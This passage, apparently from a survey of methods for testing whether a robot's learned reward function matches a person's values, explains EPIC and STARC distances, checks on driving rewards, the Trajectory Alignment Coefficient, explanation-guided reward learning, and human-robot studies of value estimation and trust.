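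Their alternative is to directly compare the robot's reward function with the person's. A program must be able to evaluate both functions on any step, but nobody has to understand how the robot's function works, so it can be a neural network.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their measure the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 for two reward functions that differ only in scale or by potential shaping, since neither can change the best policy in any environment. The calculation has two steps. The first removes potential shaping by putting each reward function into a standard form:

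$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. If someone adds a potential to the reward, the averages in the brackets change by the opposite amount and cancel it. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

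$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every weight makes no difference.

On the six-square island, rewards depend only on the state, so the standard form reduces to a constant times the difference between the reward of the state a step leads to and the average reward. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar shortcut. With "finished" as a seventh state worth zero, the person's rewards are −1 for four states and −50, 50 and 0 for the other three. The robot with −20 has the same rewards, except that −20 replaces −50. If all seven states count equally, the correlation is 0.94 and the distance is 0.17.

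The distance isn't 0, although the robot is perfectly aligned on the island, because EPIC doesn't depend on the transition rules. Gleave and colleagues give another example on a 3 × 3 grid, with two reward functions whose EPIC distance is 0.27. Both lead to the same best route if every step goes where the robot intends, but if the robot can slip, one of them leads to a safer route further from a cliff.

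EPIC also comes with a guarantee. The person's loss from a robot that is optimal under its own reward function is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the person's rewards and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the steps that the two best policies take. K is at least 1 and grows as the match gets worse. The guarantee holds under any transition rules, but it is loose. On the island ‖R‖ is about 26.7, so even with K = 1 the limit for the robot with −20 is about 750. The worst possible policy from the start square loses the person only about 270.

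In practice, the distance predicts more than it is guaranteed to. Gleave and colleagues trained reward functions by four methods in a simulated maze, then trained new policies on those reward functions in a maze with the wall moved. A policy trained on the true reward scored −6.6 in the second maze.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true one | Score in the new maze |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −6.3 |
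| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.78 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −29.1 |

The last reward function was designed to fool the measure. It equals the true one everywhere except near a single spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. These distances are computed using steps from a robot moving at random, which rarely reaches that spot. With steps from an expert, who goes straight to the goal, the distance falls to 0.00005. A mixture of expert and random steps reaches the spot more often and gives a distance of 0.40. A tester therefore has to guess where the reward function might be wrong.

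The comparison also requires the person's reward function, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest that a tester without it could compare reward functions learned by different methods and put more trust in large clusters of similar functions. Such agreement is weak evidence if the methods learned from the same careless demonstrations.

### Which distances bound the worst loss

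EPIC's guarantee measures the loss relative to the size of the rewards, but what matters to the person is how much of that reward the robot's choices could have affected. Suppose a robot has to cross a hall worth −1,000 and then settle in one of two rooms. The left room is worth 1 to the person and the right room 0, but the robot's learned reward swaps these two values. With the three states weighted equally, the EPIC distance is less than 0.001 because the hall dominates the correlation. Yet the robot always picks the worse room, losing all the reward that depended on its choice.

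*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is general. No constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds the loss, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Every environment also has pairs of reward functions that rank all policies identically but have an EPIC distance above zero.

STARC is short for "standardised reward comparison" and refers to a family of distances. Each one puts the reward functions into a standard form, divides each by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. The standard form removes potential shaping, as EPIC's does. It also removes any difference that only moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. This depends on how likely each outcome is, so STARC needs the transition rules, or at least samples from them. One such standard form gives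 each action the score

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where π can be any fixed policy, such as moving at random. The score measures how much better the action is than what π would do on average. In the example with the two rooms, the hall cancels out. The person's scores and the robot's are then exact opposites, and the distance is the largest possible.

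Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for every STARC distance d. Let J be the total reward that a policy earns by the person's reward function. If the robot's reward function rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big) \cdot d$$

for some constant U. In the other direction, there is always a pair of policies that the robot ranks this way and for which the loss is at least L · (max J − min J) · d, for some positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The theorems don't make U small, so a tester who wants a loss below some ε still has to work out U for the environment.

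EPIC cannot have a lower bound of this kind, because it has to work for every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that if the robot's actions have no effect on where it goes next, every policy earns the same reward, so the choice of reward function does no harm.

The island example shows how the two measures differ. The STARC distances below use a policy that moves at random, count only moves that stay on the map, and are halved to match EPIC's scale.

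| Robot's weights (path, water, goal) | EPIC | STARC | Person's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −50, +50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| −1, −20, +50 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| +6, −50, +50 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 54 |
| −1, −10, +50 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 34.9 |
| +50, +1, +101 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 54 |

EPIC rates the robot in the third row, which walks the path forever, as closer to the person than the perfectly aligned robot with −20. EPIC compares rewards one step at a time, so an error of 7 per path square looks small beside a range of 100, even though the robot can collect it at every step. STARC rates both aligned robots as closer to the person than the three misaligned ones.

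In a much larger comparison, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and measured how well each distance correlated with the actual loss over 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for the matching STARC distance, and 0.78 for DARD, an earlier measure that also uses the transition rules.

STARC is still unsuitable for a pass-or-fail test. A tester who required a distance below 0.05 would fail the perfectly aligned robot with −20, because the bounds, like a complete ranking of trajectories, also cover choices the robot never has to make. The values estimated from samples are also inaccurate. In a simulated arm with continuous states, the estimated distance was 0.90 for two equivalent reward functions, which should have been at distance 0, and 1.71 for an exactly opposite one. The estimates did put the five reward functions in the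 right order, so they can help a designer choose the better of two, but not decide whether the better one is good enough.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Some comparisons don't need the person's reward function, because nearly everyone would agree on the answer. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) included this idea in a list of eight checks for hand-written reward functions. They applied the list to 19 publications on training self-driving cars and studied ten of those in detail, mostly by writing to the authors.

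One check asks whether the reward function prefers a trip that ends in a crash halfway to leaving the car parked. Another asks how much risk it accepts. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0$$

so p = 5/6. This reward function would approve of a car that crashes on one trip in six. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km.

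| Problem | Reward functions examined | With the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards driving habits as well as results | 19 | 13 |
| Prefers crashing halfway to staying parked | 9 | 7 |
| Accepts more crashes per kilometre than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old has | 9 | 9 |
| Designers tuned it by trial and error | 8 | 8 |

Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, but the gaps are so large that neither point matters much.

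The habits in the first row, such as staying in the middle of the lane and not changing lanes, usually go with good driving. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The last row helps to explain why such flaws survive. The designers adjusted the weights until the trained car drove well in their own tests, so the reward function suited one learning algorithm in one set of situations. Knox and colleagues count this trial and error as a warning sign, whereas a wrong preference between two trips proves that the reward function is flawed.

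Passing all eight checks would show only that a reward function lacks some common faults. The checks also take judgement to apply. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate driving rewards. It describes driving as so complex that checking by hand whether a reward function encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical, and suggests starting from programs that generate critical traffic scenes automatically.

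### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

A single wrong preference reveals a flaw, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two flawed reward functions. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a score instead. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by total reward, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the rankings agree:

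$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only for the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 to 1.

In their example, the reward function assigns 10 to a successful trip, 0 to a parked car and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking. A person would probably rank parking above the gamble. The two rankings of these four options agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

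The score weights every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. A reward function that ranked a parked car above a successful trip but got everything else right would also score 0.67, though it would produce a car that never moves instead of one that takes reckless risks. The score also covers pairs that don't affect the best policy. Muslimani and colleagues include these deliberately, because a robot that is still learning often has to choose between mediocre options. They criticise the 2021 test for defining alignment only by the best policy. For a finished robot that plans well, the 2021 definition seems better.

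Potential shaping doesn't change the score if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse a preference.

Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning tried the coefficient on a 4 × 4 grid where an agent has to find food and water. They chose one reward function from each pair, with or without seeing each one's score, and a choice counted as successful if the chosen function trained better agents.

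| What participants saw | Successful choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.2 |
| Reward functions and scores | 93% | 2.0 |
| Reward functions, scores and a chart | 95% | 1.8 |

Both differences from the first row are statistically significant in each column. In every condition, participants could look at the ranking and at videos of all 12 ranked trajectories, so the score helped them use information they already had. Three of the 11 participants chose perfectly without the score.

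The researchers generated the ranking from how long the agent went without hunger, although the method calls for a ranking by an expert in the task. They used the same measure to decide which reward functions trained better agents, so the ranking contained no human mistakes and matched that measure exactly. A real expert would also need time to rank 12 trajectories, which the study doesn't count. Twelve were enough on this grid, where the scores correlated highly with scores from 1,200 trajectories, but they may not be enough for driving, which involves many more kinds of situation. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the use of the score from choosing between reward functions to tuning and learning them.

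### Asking the robot which features matter

A ranking shows that a reward function is wrong, but not which feature is responsible. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) have the robot itself report that feature. In their example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who always stopped for people walking dogs. The data include no dogs on their own, and they fit several rules: stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object.

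Their method, REVEALE, works in a loop:

1. From ranked trajectories, the robot calculates how probable each reward function is.
2. The tester picks a state from the data. The robot reports the reward it assigns there under the most probable reward function, and how much each feature contributes.
3. The tester accepts or rejects this explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester either gives the correct contributions or compares the explanation with one from another probable reward function and picks the better of the two.
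5. The robot updates the probabilities and starts again from step 2, until its explanations pass in every test state.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud et al., 2024) gives a sample answer for a pedestrian with two dogs: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the combination and 0.1 for other objects. The low number for dogs suggests that the car might not stop for a stray. The tester can see this without having thought of strays beforehand.

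That is an advantage over the 2021 test. The 2021 test can check unfamiliar situations if somebody thinks to include them in its list of environments, although Mahmud and colleagues claim it can't check them at all.

The experiments used three kinds of explanation. The gradient shows how the reward changes as each feature changes. A saliency map shows the size of that change without its sign. LIME, a general tool for explaining learned models, fits a simple linear formula to the reward function around the chosen state. If the reward is a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single correct gradient from the tester determines the whole reward function. A single correct saliency map leaves the sign of each weight unknown, so with five features there are 32 possible reward functions.

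The training data in each of the five test domains had a misleading pattern. The table compares the average reward over 60 runs for robots trained with no explanations and robots trained with the tester choosing between pairs of explanations.

| Domain | Pattern in the training data | No explanations | Gradient | Saliency map | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | water always in the same places | −6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
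| DogWalk | dogs always with people | −4.2 | −2.0 | −15.6 | −2.0 |
| LavaLand | no lava | −7.7 | −2.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| AVNav | roads with good phone signal have more accidents | −6.2 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| CoinRush | coins and enemies always the same colours | 0.0 | 29.1 | 28.6 | 29.3 |

Gradient explanations brought the robot close to the best possible reward in four domains and helped in the fifth. Without them, accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks, because further trajectories repeated the same patterns. In the first three domains, the reward is a weighted sum, so a tester who judges gradients is judging the robot's weights, and readable weights were already the easiest case for the 2021 test. AVNav and CoinRush are better evidence because they use neural networks. A network's gradient at one state may not hold at another,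 so even if a tester approves the explanation for a state next to a pedestrian with dogs, the reward for a dog alone may be wrong.

### Explanations that mislead

The saliency maps in DogWalk were worse than no explanation. They correctly identified dogs as important but couldn't show whether a dog was a reason to stop or to keep going. A tester would have approved this accurate but incomplete explanation, and the robot would have learned the wrong lesson from the approval.

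A tester can also misread a good explanation, but Mahmud and colleagues assume that all the feedback is correct, and they report no human participants. For weighted sums, the update gives zero probability to any reward function that conflicts with even one answer, so one mistake can permanently exclude the right one. The experiments in these domains used 64 comparisons, and a person who judged each comparison correctly 99% of the time would judge all 64 correctly only 53% of the time. In their 2024 article, they leave guarantees that allow for an inaccurate judge to future work.

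User studies suggest that mistakes would be common. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson et al. (2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars alone, which are closest to what a tester of reward functions needs, did not significantly improve understanding.

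How well an explanation works may also depend on the task. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) therefore compared a broad range of techniques for explaining rewards in scenarios of varying complexity. In later experiments with people, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) linked understanding to how informative an explanation was and workload to how complex it was. It uses this trade-off between informativeness and complexity to generate simplified explanations automatically. Simplifying is risky for a tester because the explanation may leave out the feature the robot has wrong. An explanation can list all four of the coffee-carrying robot's weights, but a summary of a neural network has to leave something out.

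An explanation can be useful even when it is only part of the test. In the scout experiment, robots explain themselves during a joint task. Merker and colleagues' coffee-carrying robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations of them.

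## The scout experiment: people and robots estimating each other's values

The tests described so far examine a robot that has finished learning. Many robots will have to learn what their user wants while they work, and the user will have to judge from a few messages whether the robots have learned it correctly. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, studied both tasks in a computer game. Three robots estimated a person's reward weights from the person's answers, and the person guessed the robots' current estimates.

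The game therefore involves three sets of weights: the person's true weights, the robots' estimate of them, and the person's estimate of the robots' estimate. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, lists all three. The robots have no values of their own and act on their estimate. In this work, alignment is "bidirectional" if the robots' estimate approaches the true weights and the person's estimate approaches the robots' estimate.

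### The game

The human player commands three robot scouts. The scouts must cross a 20-by-20 map of squares, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left, and they see what a square contains only when they are close to it. They can pursue four goals on the way: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring squares and collecting gold bricks. These goals conflict, since a scout that stops for gold arrives later. The result of a game is a weighted sum of the scores on the four goals, with weights that add up to 1.

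Only the commander knows the weights, but the commander can't move, steer the scouts or tell them the weights. In each round of communication, each scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. A scout follows an accepted route as far as unexpected obstacles allow. After a rejection, it plans a new route using the updated weights. The scouts may make only one set of proposals per round. If they could keep proposing routes until the commander agreed, the commander would in effect be steering them.

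Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' planning problem has about 10^126 possible courses of play, compared with about 10^123 for chess. But the scouts have only about 48 yes-or-no answers as evidence, because games lasted about 16 rounds on average.

### What the scouts infer from an acceptance

The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 for each goal. To interpret an answer about a route, their program compares the candidate plans that include the route with those that don't. Let d be the difference in scores on the four goals, and θ the current estimate of the weights. The program assumes that the commander accepts with probability

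$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_1\, \theta \cdot d}}$$

This is the noisily rational model from the first section, applied to a choice between including the route and leaving it out. Once the answer arrives, the program changes the weights so as to make that answer more probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g, \qquad g = \begin{cases} \beta_1\,(1 - P(\text{accept}))\, d & \text{after an acceptance} \\ -\beta_1\, P(\text{accept})\, d & \text{after a rejection} \end{cases}$$

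The number η sets the step size. The program then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they again add up to 1.

Suppose a scout proposes a detour to inspect a suspicious circuit. The detour costs one point on time, gains two on devices and one on exploration, and makes no difference to gold. With equal weights it is worth 0.25 × (−1 + 2 + 1) = 0.5, so with β₁ = 1 the scouts expect the commander to accept with a probability of 62%. With η = 0.1, the weights change as follows:

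| | Time | Devices | Exploration | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After an acceptance | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| After a rejection | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

After an acceptance, each point of d changes the corresponding weight by 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. The weight for time falls by 0.038, the weight for devices rises by 0.076 and the weight for exploration rises by 0.038. The weights then add up to 1.076, so the program subtracts 0.019 from each to bring the total back to 1. This lowers even the weight for gold, which the detour didn't affect. A rejection changes the weights more because the scouts had estimated that acceptance was more likely.

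### Why this answer and not another

This update treats the commander as someone who judges each route on its merits. A commander who knows that the scouts are learning might answer differently in order to teach them. Suppose the true weights are 0.3 for time, 0.2 for devices, 0.1 for exploration and 0.4 for gold. The detour is then worth −0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2 to the commander, who would accept it on its merits. But accepting it would increase the distance between the scouts' weights and the true ones from 0.22 to 0.28, while rejecting it would reduce the distance to 0.18, so a commander who wanted to teach the scouts would reject it.

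Yuan and colleagues call the simple reading of an answer "level-1 theory of mind" and the reading that allows for teaching "level-2". They compare the level-2 reading to everyday conversation, in which someone who asks for warm coffee probably doesn't want it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". In the level-2 model, the commander considers all eight combinations of answers and tends to choose the one that would bring the scouts closest to the true weights θ*:

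$$P(m \mid \theta^*) \propto e^{-\beta_2 \lVert \theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^* \rVert^2}$$

Here m is a combination of answers, and η g(m) is the level-1 step that the scouts would take after receiving it. The scouts don't know θ*, so their program uses the result of the level-1 step in its place. It then takes an additional step, based on the difference between the answers it received and the average of those it might have received:

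$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2 \eta^2 \big( g(m) - \mathbb{E}[g(m')] \big)$$

For the detour, with β₂ = 1, this makes the step about a quarter longer after an acceptance and about a sixth longer after a rejection. With a single proposal, the level-2 reading can only lengthen the step, but with three proposals it also changes how much each answer counts. The program substitutes its own level-1 result for the true weights, so if a single answer pointed the wrong way, the additional step can't correct it and takes the scouts further in that direction.

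The method builds on *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), in which a learner also draws information from the examples a teacher chose not to use. When the teacher was a helpful program, this learner converged within 2,000 steps, while a learner that ignored the teacher's intentions made limited progress on most tasks. Yuan also had people teach the learner about rewards on maps of 8 by 8 squares. They taught it less well than the program did, but the learner still benefited somewhat from assuming they were trying to help. When the examples were random, the assumption didn't help at all. Yuan attributes this to the learner reading too much into the examples, a mistake Milli and Dragan had warned about.

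The scout experiment can't show whether the level-2 reading helped, because the scouts used both readings in every game and no group played with level-1 scouts for comparison.

### Why the scouts propose their best plan

A program that learns by asking questions usually picks the question likely to yield the most information. The scouts instead propose the plan that scores best under their current weights. Yuan and colleagues chose this for two reasons. First, the most informative proposal is usually also the most uncertain one, so a commander who saw only such proposals might think the scouts unreliable. Second, the best plan shows the commander the scouts' current estimate of the commander's values. If devices matter a great deal and all three routes ignore them, the commander can see the mistake and correct it.

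The scouts learn less from each answer as a result. If they are 90% sure that the commander will accept a route, the answer gives them, on average, less than half as much information as it would if they considered the question a toss-up. The commander can't learn everything from a best plan either, because many different weights can lead to the same route. The 2021 test doesn't have to make this compromise, because its questions only have to separate good weights from bad ones.

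### What the scouts and the commanders learned

The players were students from two campuses of the University of California, who took part in a web browser for course credit. A total of 167 passed a quiz on the rules and began the game. Nineteen failed the attention checks, which left 148, and the researchers removed another 13 as statistical outliers. The remaining 135 formed three groups of 45, which differed only in what the scouts told them:

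| Group | What accompanied each proposed route |
|---|---|
| Proposal only | a sentence stating which scout proposed the route |
| Brief explanation | a sentence on its main benefit, such as being in the top 1% of routes for saving time |
| Full explanation | the same sentence, plus what the scout would give up and how the scouts' weights were changing |

Participants rated each round's proposals and explanations, and the program used the ratings to choose its wording and to shorten messages it had already given. After every second round, participants set four sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using. After every fifth round, they answered two questions about trust. The scouts didn't use the slider settings or the trust answers.

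Yuan and colleagues scored both kinds of estimate by Kendall's rank correlation, the same kind of measure as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in the previous section. It also runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The four goals make six pairs, and without ties, a correlation of 0.2 means 60% of the pairs are in the right order, while 0.5 means 75%.

| Group | Scouts' estimate of the true weights, at the end | Commanders' estimate of the scouts' weights, start to end | Average game |
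|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 0.2 | no improvement (p = 0.776) | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | improved (p = 0.002) | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | improved (p = 0.007) | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts in all three groups learned something, mostly in the first quarter of the game, and the groups already differed significantly by then. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. Since the scouts ran the same program in every group, the explanations must have worked by changing the commanders' answers. Commanders apparently gave more useful feedback about a route when they knew why a scout wanted to take it.

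Commanders who received no explanations saw where the scouts wanted to go for about 15 rounds, but their estimates of the scouts' weights were no better at the end of the game than at the start. The full-explanation group made the best estimates from the halfway point on. Its advantage over the brief-explanation group was modest, with p-values between 0.019 and 0.031, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The full explanations also described how the scouts' weights were changing, and commanders then used sliders to estimate those weights, so a good score partly reflects careful reading.

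Commanders given full explanations understood the scouts better than those given brief ones, but didn't teach them significantly better. Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Following three scouts and a map may have left the commanders no attention for the extra detail. And a rough idea of the scouts' weights may be enough to pick the best of only eight combinations of answers.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants were asked how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was. The scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so participants in every group had good reason to trust them. People can also misjudge how well they understand a robot. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022) reports a separate study in which 202 people watched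 simulated robots move and then judged which objects each could reach. Their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.11 with how easy they said the judgments were.

### How good a test it is

A commander setting the sliders is informally doing what a tester does when working out a robot's weights to compare them with the right ones. The proposal-only group's result suggests that working alongside a robot may not be enough to check its values. But nobody asked the commanders to judge whether the robot's weights were right, so the experiment has no false positive or false negative rates.

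The researchers assigned participants one of seven sets of weights: four with one dominant goal, two with two equally important goals and one that valued everything except gold. They therefore knew the right answer, unlike Brown and colleagues in their driving pilot. But the commanders could also see their values on screen throughout the game, whereas the person with the coffee cup has no such display and might answer less consistently. The experiment shows that the scouts can partly recover weights that someone has been told to apply, which is easier than discovering what someone wants.

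During a game, the commander's weights stayed fixed and only the estimates changed. The scouts had no values that could conflict with those weights. "Bidirectional" therefore means that the person's and the scouts' estimates improved together, not that both sides adjusted their values until they agreed.

A ranking of four goals is also a coarse measure because it ignores the sizes of the weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 for time, 0.2 for devices, 0.07 for exploration and 0.03 for gold, and the scouts estimate 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The two rankings are identical, so their correlation is 1. Now suppose a scout can give up one point on time to gain two on devices. This is worth −0.28 + 0.52 = 0.24 under the scouts' weights but −0.7 + 0.4 = −0.3 under the true weights, so the scouts would keep making detours that the commander doesn't want.

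In other cases the correlation may be too harsh. If a commander has one dominant goal and three others of equal weight, scouts that correctly rank the dominant goal first will still rank the other three in some order, which limits their score to 0.71 under the formula from the previous section. An average of 0.5 may therefore be closer to the best achievable score than it looks.

Yuan and colleagues removed participants whose alignment scores were unusually high or low at any point in the game. Removing these outliers matters more for a test than for a study of averages. If the scouts badly misread the commander in some of the 13 removed games, a tester would want to see those games in particular.

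The experiment also didn't establish whether better estimates led to better games, which the researchers left for future work. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* describes a statistical analysis in which Sanneman and Shah found two separate components of alignment, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment. The ranking of goals is closest to feature alignment, while the 2021 definition of alignment is entirely about policy.

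### Inferring the robot's belief from its actions

In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, the simulated cook always knew exactly what the robot believed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop this assumption. Their simulated person has to work out the robot's belief from what the robot does, using a standard technique called a particle filter:

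1. Start with 100 guesses about the robot's belief. Each guess is a complete set of probabilities for what the person might want.
2. After each exchange, update every guess in the way the robot would update its belief after seeing the person's last action.
3. Give each guess a weight according to how well it predicts what the robot does next.
4. Make copies of the guesses with high weights to replace those with low weights, so that there are again 100.

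Suppose a cook has three guesses about how likely a robot thinks it is that the dish is salad rather than soup: 20%, 60% and 90%. The robot reaches for the spinach, which goes only in salad. At 20%, it would have reached for a soup ingredient, so the cook can rule out 20%. The cook can't choose between the other two guesses, because the robot would take the spinach at either 60% or 90%. A robot's actions can show which option it thinks most likely without showing how sure it is.

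The person then uses the estimated belief to choose actions that will teach the robot, as Fisac and colleagues' cook does. The method models the person more realistically, but the robot can't see the person's estimate of its belief, so it assumes that the estimate is correct when it interprets the person's actions.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen and on a grid with good and bad squares, averaging ten runs of each experiment. In the kitchen, the robot became more confident of the correct recipe than robots using three other methods. One of those methods also modelled the person as noisily rational but left out the person's estimate of the robot's belief. The robot also earned the most reward in the two largest kitchens, one with eight recipes and five kinds of ingredient, the other with ten recipes and six kinds. On the grid, its estimate of the person's values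 was the closest to the truth, though all the estimates fluctuated more than in the kitchen.

They then varied the person's reliability, β, in kitchen runs of 500 steps:

| β | Step at which the person's estimate settled close to the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 1 | about 260 |
| 5 | about 140 |
| 10 | about 80 |

At β = 10, the person's estimate settled fastest, but the robot ended up less sure of the correct recipe than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that a nearly perfect decision-maker takes fewer actions that teach the robot something. They conclude that a person can know exactly what the robot believes while the robot is still wrong about what the person wants. That is a failure for a team trying to cook dinner, but a tester needs an accurate estimate of a mistaken robot's belief to see the mistake.

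No people took part in these experiments, and the scout experiment suggests that people might not do as well as the simulated person, which keeps track of 100 guesses and learns only from the robot's actions. The proposal-only group similarly saw proposed routes without explanations, and its estimates didn't improve. People would also need patience, since even the fastest run took about 80 steps, while the scouts' games had about 16 rounds of proposals.

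### Matched values, trust and team performance

Much of the work on value alignment assumes that a person and a robot do better together if their values match. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and two co-workers (2023) tested this assumption with 54 students at the University of Michigan. Unlike the commanders, the students used their own preferences.

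Each participant led a simulated soldier through 40 sites, some of which contained gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a robot adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, but the participant made the final decision. Sending in the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. Without it, the soldier lost 5 points of health if a gunman was there. The reward function had only two weights, for health and time, which added up to 1, so the adviser had to learn only one number.

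Each participant completed three missions, each with a different adviser. One used fixed weights and assumed that the participant shared them. Another estimated the participant's weights from their choices and used those weights to predict how the participant would react, but still based its advice on its own weights. The last one estimated the participant's weights and adopted them. In one experiment, with 30 participants, the advisers that learned started from an estimate based on earlier players. In the other, with 24 participants, they started by treating all possible weights as equally likely.

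| | Fixed weights | Learned but not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Sites where the participant took the advice | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance, from 0 to 100 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Sites where the participant took the advice | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
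| Team performance, from 0 to 100 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the adviser had no starting estimate, participants trusted it significantly more if it adopted their weights. They also took its advice more often and reported a lower workload. An adviser that learned their weights but didn't adopt them earned hardly any more trust than one that never learned. When the adviser had a good starting estimate, adopting the participant's weights brought no benefit. Participants said they would be less willing to rely on an adviser that adopted their weights than on one with fixed weights (p = 0.012), perhaps because its small adjustments made it harder to predict.

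Team performance is the share of health and time left at the end, weighted by the participant's own stated preferences. It didn't differ significantly between advisers in either experiment. The researchers attribute this to participants usually having enough information to decide well without the adviser, so they could ignore bad advice. The samples were also small, and scores in the second experiment had standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, so a real improvement of a few points could easily have gone undetected.

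Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, combine the 24-person experiment with a simulation of the same task. In the simulation, mismatched values reduced trust only when threats were common. Suppose the adviser's health weight is 0.5 and the person's is 0.7, with the remaining weight on time, and that an unprotected encounter and a delay each lose 10 points before weighting. At a site with a 30% threat, both would skip the armoured robot. The person's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1 points without the robot, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3 points from the delay of using it. At a site with a 70% threat, the person's expected loss without the robot rises to 4.9 points, so they want to use it. The adviser still advises against it, because by its weights going without the robot loses 3.5 points and the delay loses 5. As with the mazes where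 the cheese is always in the corner, a person who had seen only low-risk sites could not have known that the adviser's values were different.

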